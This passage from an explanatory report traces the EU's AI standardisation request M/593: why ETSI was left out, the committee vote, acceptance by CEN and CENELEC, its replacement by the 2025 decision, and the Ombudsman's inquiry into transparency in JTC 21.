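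The European Commission replaced this duty with a looser one in the articles of M/593. CEN and CENELEC had to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate and explain in their reports how they had done so. The December wording would have guaranteed ETSI a discussion before CEN and CENELEC settled their plans, but under the adopted articles they could read ETSI's published documents and decide for themselves what was relevant.

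In 2025 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to "endeavour to establish appropriate modes of cooperation" with ETSI. It also named testing and validation procedures as an area where ETSI's work might be useful. But by November 2025, Hennessy and Mügge had found no ETSI standard among those planned as harmonised standards for the AI Act.

### Bitkom's objection

Bitkom (2022) welcomed the early timing of the request but urged the Commission and the Member States to send it to ETSI as well as CEN and CENELEC. It argued that leaving out ETSI would exclude the whole telecommunications sector. Network operators use AI to balance traffic and improve efficiency, and their experts already work in ETSI. Moving to other organisations would be costly, especially for small firms.

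Bitkom also argued that the Commission's concerns about voting would soon be resolved. ETSI had presented the necessary changes to its General Assembly in November 2022 and planned to ask for approval in March 2023. Bitkom suggested that the Commission could make the request conditional on those changes if it still had doubts. It added that ETSI usually decides on standards by consensus, so voting rights matter less than they seem to.

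The proposal for a conditional request is the most convincing part of this case. ETSI would have had to accept the request before the new rule applied, but the decisions to adopt the finished standards would have come much later, under the new rule. National bodies would then have made the final decision, as the Commission wanted. A conditional request would also have kept ETSI's security experts directly involved.

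The point about consensus is weaker, because members who know they would lose a vote have less reason to hold out. Voting rights can therefore influence a decision even when nobody votes.

Bitkom's claim about the telecommunications sector is also overstated. Telecommunications companies could join JTC 21 through national standards bodies, although at some cost. The request concerned high-risk AI systems, and Bitkom did not show that systems for balancing network traffic would be high-risk. Bitkom also relied on the rule in Article 10(1) that standards must be market-driven. That rule applies to the standards, and the same article lets the Commission choose "one or more" organisations.

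Bitkom had an interest in the outcome because its members included almost all the large global technology companies. But 80% of its members were headquartered in Germany, so it did not represent only foreign firms.

### The charge of protectionism

American critics had already attacked the Commission's policy before it dropped ETSI. In September 2022, *How the EU Is Using Technology Standards as a Protectionist Tool*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accused the EU of systematically excluding US firms from standards work. In a press release the same month, *The EU Is Creating Exclusionary Technical Standards in a Protectionist Bid*, ITIF's Nigel Cory spoke of "a major protectionist turn on tech standards". Given their date, both concern the wider reform and not the choice of addressees for the AI request.

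*In Support of Market-Driven Standards* (Bauer, Erixon and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the European think tank ECIPE, argued that the reform would turn one European discussion into 30 national ones. Multinationals could afford to take part in all of them but small companies could not, so the reform might strengthen the companies whose influence the Commission wanted to limit. It could also slow the work down, because each national body would need to form a position. The paper recommended helping more European firms to take part instead.

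JTC 21's membership partly supports this argument. According to Hennessy and Mügge, the committee has more than 1,000 experts, including many from large technology companies. Sending the request to CEN and CENELEC did not keep American firms out of the drafting. This weakens ITIF's charge of exclusion, at least for the AI standards, but it also suggests that choosing these organisations did little to reduce corporate influence over the text.

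The European Parliament and Council set out the EU's general policy in the recitals of Regulation 2022/2480, where they welcomed cooperation with international stakeholders and restricted only who takes the decisions on requested standards. Gwenole Cozigou, a senior Commission official, defended the policy to the Parliament in June 2022 as protecting the "integrity" of the European standardisation system, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to preserve integrity of European standardisation system*.

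### The trade-law argument

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also requires members, including the EU, to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for their technical regulations. A critic could therefore argue that the EU should have started from ISO and IEC texts instead of requesting its own.

The agreement allows an exception where an international standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as protecting human health and safety. It does not name fundamental rights, but its list of objectives is open, so the EU could argue that they count too. The finding on ISO/IEC 42001 would help the EU's case, because a standard designed around a company's objectives may be a poor way to protect job applicants.

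It is also unclear whether Article 2.4 applies, because it covers technical regulations, which are compulsory, and the standards requested in M/593 were voluntary and had no special legal effect. A separate code in the agreement asks standards bodies to base their standards on international ones, with a similar exception that expressly includes cases where these would give an insufficient level of protection. Harmonised standards under the AI Act are harder to classify, because they remain voluntary but give companies a considerable legal advantage.

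Even where the exception applies, the duty to use "relevant parts" makes it hard to justify ignoring an international text entirely. Reusing suitable clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, as the Joint Research Centre advises, is therefore safer under trade law than rejecting the whole standard.

The dispute over foreign influence has since moved from voting on standards to drafting them. In a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, the Commission wants to bar companies from work on standards it requests if they are linked to countries it considers a cybersecurity risk. ETSI has objected that this could harm the EU's competitiveness and global influence, according to Resilience Media.

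## The committee vote, adoption, acceptance and replacement

After choosing CEN and CENELEC, the Commission still had to put its draft to the Member States before it could adopt the request.

### Why a request needs a formal decision

Before Regulation 1025/2012 took effect in January 2013, a mandate was an informal document. According to the European Commission's *Article 25 Report to the European Parliament and the Council* (2015), the law required the Commission only to consult a standing committee of national representatives, whose opinion was not binding. The Commission then finished the text on its own and sent it to the standards bodies two to five months later. It usually set no deadline for a reply, and the bodies often accepted only the parts they could fund or were interested in.

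When the Commission proposed the Regulation in 2011, it wanted to keep this arrangement, but the Parliament and the Council decided that the Member States should control how the Commission used this power. Each request has since been an implementing decision, which the Commission must submit to the Committee on Standards before adopting it.

This change was important for the AI request, which was made before the law it was meant to support. Under the old rules, the Commission could have sent the request even if every government had objected.

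The new procedure may have slowed requests down, but the evidence is weak. The European Commission put the average preparation time at 363 days under the old rules and 420 days under the new ones. The second average covers only nine requests, whose times varied so widely that the difference could be due to chance. M/593 took 474 days from its announcement in the work programme to its adoption, which is not unusual compared with these figures, although the Commission counted from a different starting point.

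### How the Committee on Standards votes

Before the vote, the Commission must complete the consultations that Article 10(2) of the Regulation requires. If the relevant law has its own committee of Member States, the Commission consults that committee. No such committee existed for AI in 2023, but for the 2025 request the Commission could consult the AI Board, a body of national representatives created by the AI Act.

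The chair of the Committee on Standards must report the experts' views to the members before they give their opinion. Members have at least two weeks to consider a draft, and in practice they get four to six.

The committee then votes under the examination procedure of Regulation (EU) No 182/2011, which uses the same qualified majority as the Council. The chair, a Commission official, has no vote. A draft needs the support of:

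- at least 55% of the Member States, which is 14.85 of 27 and therefore 15 states;
- states with at least 65% of the EU's population, or about 291 million of the 448 million people who lived in the EU in 2023.

The population rule gives large states more weight. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the population, so the other 24 states fall short of 65%. But the EU treaties require at least four states to block a draft on population grounds, so these three would need one more.

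A negative opinion requires the same majority against the draft. If neither side reaches it, the committee has given no opinion. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) on the work of such committees explains what happens in each case:

| Result | Votes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive opinion | 15 or more states with 65% of the population in favour | The Commission adopts the request |
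| Negative opinion | 15 or more states with 65% of the population against | The Commission cannot adopt it |
| No opinion | Neither majority | The Commission may adopt it, with three exceptions |

If the committee gives no opinion, the Commission cannot adopt the draft when a simple majority of the members (14 of 27) opposes it, when the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion, or when the draft concerns certain sensitive areas.

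Under Regulation 182/2011, the Commission may be unable to adopt a measure that concerns the protection of human health or safety without a positive committee opinion. This might have applied to the AI request, which was partly about risks to health and safety. The Commission could have replied that a request for voluntary standards does not itself regulate safety.

If the committee blocks a draft, the Commission can submit an amended version or take the original to an appeal committee, which also consists of Member State representatives. If the appeal committee gives a negative opinion, the Commission cannot adopt that draft. The Parliament has no vote at either stage. It can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but the Commission only has to review the draft and may keep it unchanged.

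### The vote on M/593 and its adoption

The Commission adopted M/593 on 22 May 2023, so no negative opinion from the committee can have remained in force at that point. Adoption alone does not show whether the committee gave a positive opinion or no opinion, or how each member state voted.

In recital 26 of its 2025 decision, the European Commission stated that the measures were "in accordance with the opinion of the Committee". In an adopted decision, this wording normally means that the committee gave a positive opinion, but it does not show the date or the number of votes. The Commission had already included the same sentence in its January 2025 draft, where it was not evidence of a positive opinion.

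A positive opinion on M/593 is also likely because Member States rarely reject a Commission draft. The European Commission reports that in 2024 its agriculture committees gave 84 positive opinions and no negative ones, and twice gave no opinion. Those committees deal with other subjects, but the Commission has the same reason to settle objections before a vote in any committee.

The date of the vote is harder to establish. In its 2015 report, the European Commission assumed that the standards bodies would be notified about three weeks after the committee voted. If M/593 followed that pattern, the vote took place around the beginning of May 2023.

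### Acceptance by CEN and CENELEC

Under Article 10(3), a European standardisation organisation has one month from receiving a request to accept or refuse it. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC make this decision on the advice of the ad hoc group.

CEN's technical board dealt with M/593 in resolution CEN/BT C058/2023, which iTeh lists without a date. In its 2023 report to the Commission on how it applied the Regulation, CENELEC recorded that it had accepted M/593 within the month allowed. If the Commission sent out the decision promptly, CENELEC accepted the request by about late June 2023. CENELEC applied the voting rules required by Regulation 2022/2480 only from M/595 onwards, so it accepted M/593 under the old rules.

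The standards bodies can no longer accept a request in part or attach conditions. By accepting M/593, they took on all ten subjects and the duties to plan the work and report on it. They could not guarantee the result, because their national members still had to agree on each standard. When the work fell behind, the Commission imposed no penalty but extended the deadline and asked for more frequent reports.

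If CEN and CENELEC had refused the request in 2023, JTC 21 could have continued its own projects, but the Commission would have had no request for AI standards and no agreed list of subjects or deadline. Article 41 of the AI Act later provided an alternative. If the standards bodies refuse a request for harmonised standards or miss its deadline, the Commission may, subject to further conditions, adopt "common specifications", which are its own technical rules and also give a presumption of conformity.

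### The delays and the draft amendment

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in their six-monthly report that the work was significantly delayed. The AI Act had entered into force the month before, so the Commission had two reasons to revise M/593. It had already announced in the work programme for 2024 that it intended to do so.

The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), dated 14 January 2025, would have kept M/593 in force with new terms. The Commission invited comments until 11 February. It proposed to replace "European standards" with "harmonised standards", refer to the AI Act instead of the proposal for it, and rewrite Annex II to match the Act's final text.

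The Commission said more time was needed partly because no one had previously built on product safety law to write detailed specifications, including test methods, for the risks AI poses to fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure how much lead a toy releases, but there is no agreed test for whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly.

The draft amendment also shows that the Commission had changed the timetable before it adopted M/593. The decision was due to expire on 28 February 2026, three months later than in the December 2022 draft.

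### The 2025 decision

Because the changes had become so extensive, the Commission dropped the amendment and on 23 June 2025 replaced M/593 outright with Implementing Decision C(2025) 3871:

| | M/593 | 2025 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents requested | European standards | Harmonised standards |
| Purpose | Support for Union policy on AI | Support for the AI Act |
| Progress reports | Every six months | Every three months |
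| Final report due | 30 April 2025 | 31 August 2025 |
| Expiry | 28 February 2026 | 28 February 2027 |

The standards were also due by 31 August 2025. The Commission had chosen this date in January, when more than seven months remained, and kept it even though adoption took until late June, leaving 69 days.

CEN and CENELEC could take up to a month of this time to decide whether to accept the request, and two months to submit an updated work programme. The work programme could therefore arrive about a week before the finished standards were due. The first three-monthly report would have been due after the final report.

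The deadline was unrealistic, but the later expiry date helped protect the work by keeping the request in force for another 18 months. Missing the deadline met one of the conditions for common specifications. However, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to develop them at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gap.

The 2025 request, which CEN and CENELEC number M/613, is legally a separate request rather than an amendment, because Article 4 of the 2025 decision repeals M/593. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *M/613* nevertheless gives its title as "Artificial Intelligence_Amd 1 to M/593", a label that probably goes back to the January draft. The label also fits what happened in practice, since JTC 21 continued the same work on the same ten subjects, and the European Commission itself called the 2025 request "an amended version".

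Article 5 appears to contain a mistake. In the copy of the European Commission's decision hosted by the consultancy IBF Solutions, it provides that if CEN and CENELEC refuse the new request, "Implementing Decision C(2019) 4281 in its version of 22 May 2023" continues to apply. M/593 has that date, but its number is C(2023) 3215, which the January draft used in the equivalent clause.

The mistake would have mattered only if the standards bodies had refused the request. They could then have argued about whether M/593 was still in force, because the same decision had repealed it. The Commission later described the request as the basis for JTC 21's work, which implies that the bodies accepted it.

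### The Commission's responsibility after acceptance

CEN and CENELEC write the standards, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that the Commission remains responsible for supervising the system. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court ruled that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It noted that the Commission subjects the drafting to "detailed monitoring". The European Ombudsman quotes this passage in the letter opening an inquiry into the AI standards.

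In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations sought free access to harmonised standards, including standards for toys. CEN's national members sell such standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read the law that affects them.

Both rulings concern harmonised standards. Standards written only under M/593 would not have been harmonised standards, so the rulings would not have given the public a right to read them. The debate about the timing of the early request largely overlooked this disadvantage. The 2025 decision instead asked for standards that the Commission could cite.

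The European Commission acknowledged in recital 23 of that decision that people may request access to the standards under EU law. In its firmer January draft, the Commission had written that CEN and CENELEC "recognise" this possibility and that access "has to be granted" where the access rules apply.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how JTC 21 writes the standards. It wanted the Commission to disclose which organisations the experts worked for, which clients the consultants represented, and what participants discussed in meetings. It also argued that large technology companies dominated the work.

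The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the final drafts, but did not accept responsibility for their technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they could explain the Act but could not vote or write the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

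That review is good evidence of real supervision, but other parts of the reply are weaker. The Commission listed its Vademecum among the improvements it had made after *James Elliott*, although it had published the handbook a year before the judgment. It also said that progress reports were due every six months, but the 2025 decision had shortened the interval to three.

The Commission held no official figures on whom the experts in JTC 21 represented. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This does not settle the complaint, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. Civil society groups do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

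The Commission refused to release minutes and other working documents. It argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not cover it, and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The commercial argument is reasonable for draft standards, which the national bodies will later sell in their final form, but much less convincing for a list of meeting attendees.

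In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to documents from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission could use to demand more transparency.

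The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had a meaningful review in place before approval, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions.

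The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her authority. A change in the law could go further. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reported in October that the Commission had proposed replacing the existing standardisation regulation with a new one, so the Parliament and the Council will be able to add such duties.

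The Commission had cited no harmonised standard for the AI Act by February 2026, and in May iTeh still listed the standards under M/593 as drafts. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still referred to the organisations "tasked with developing" the standards.
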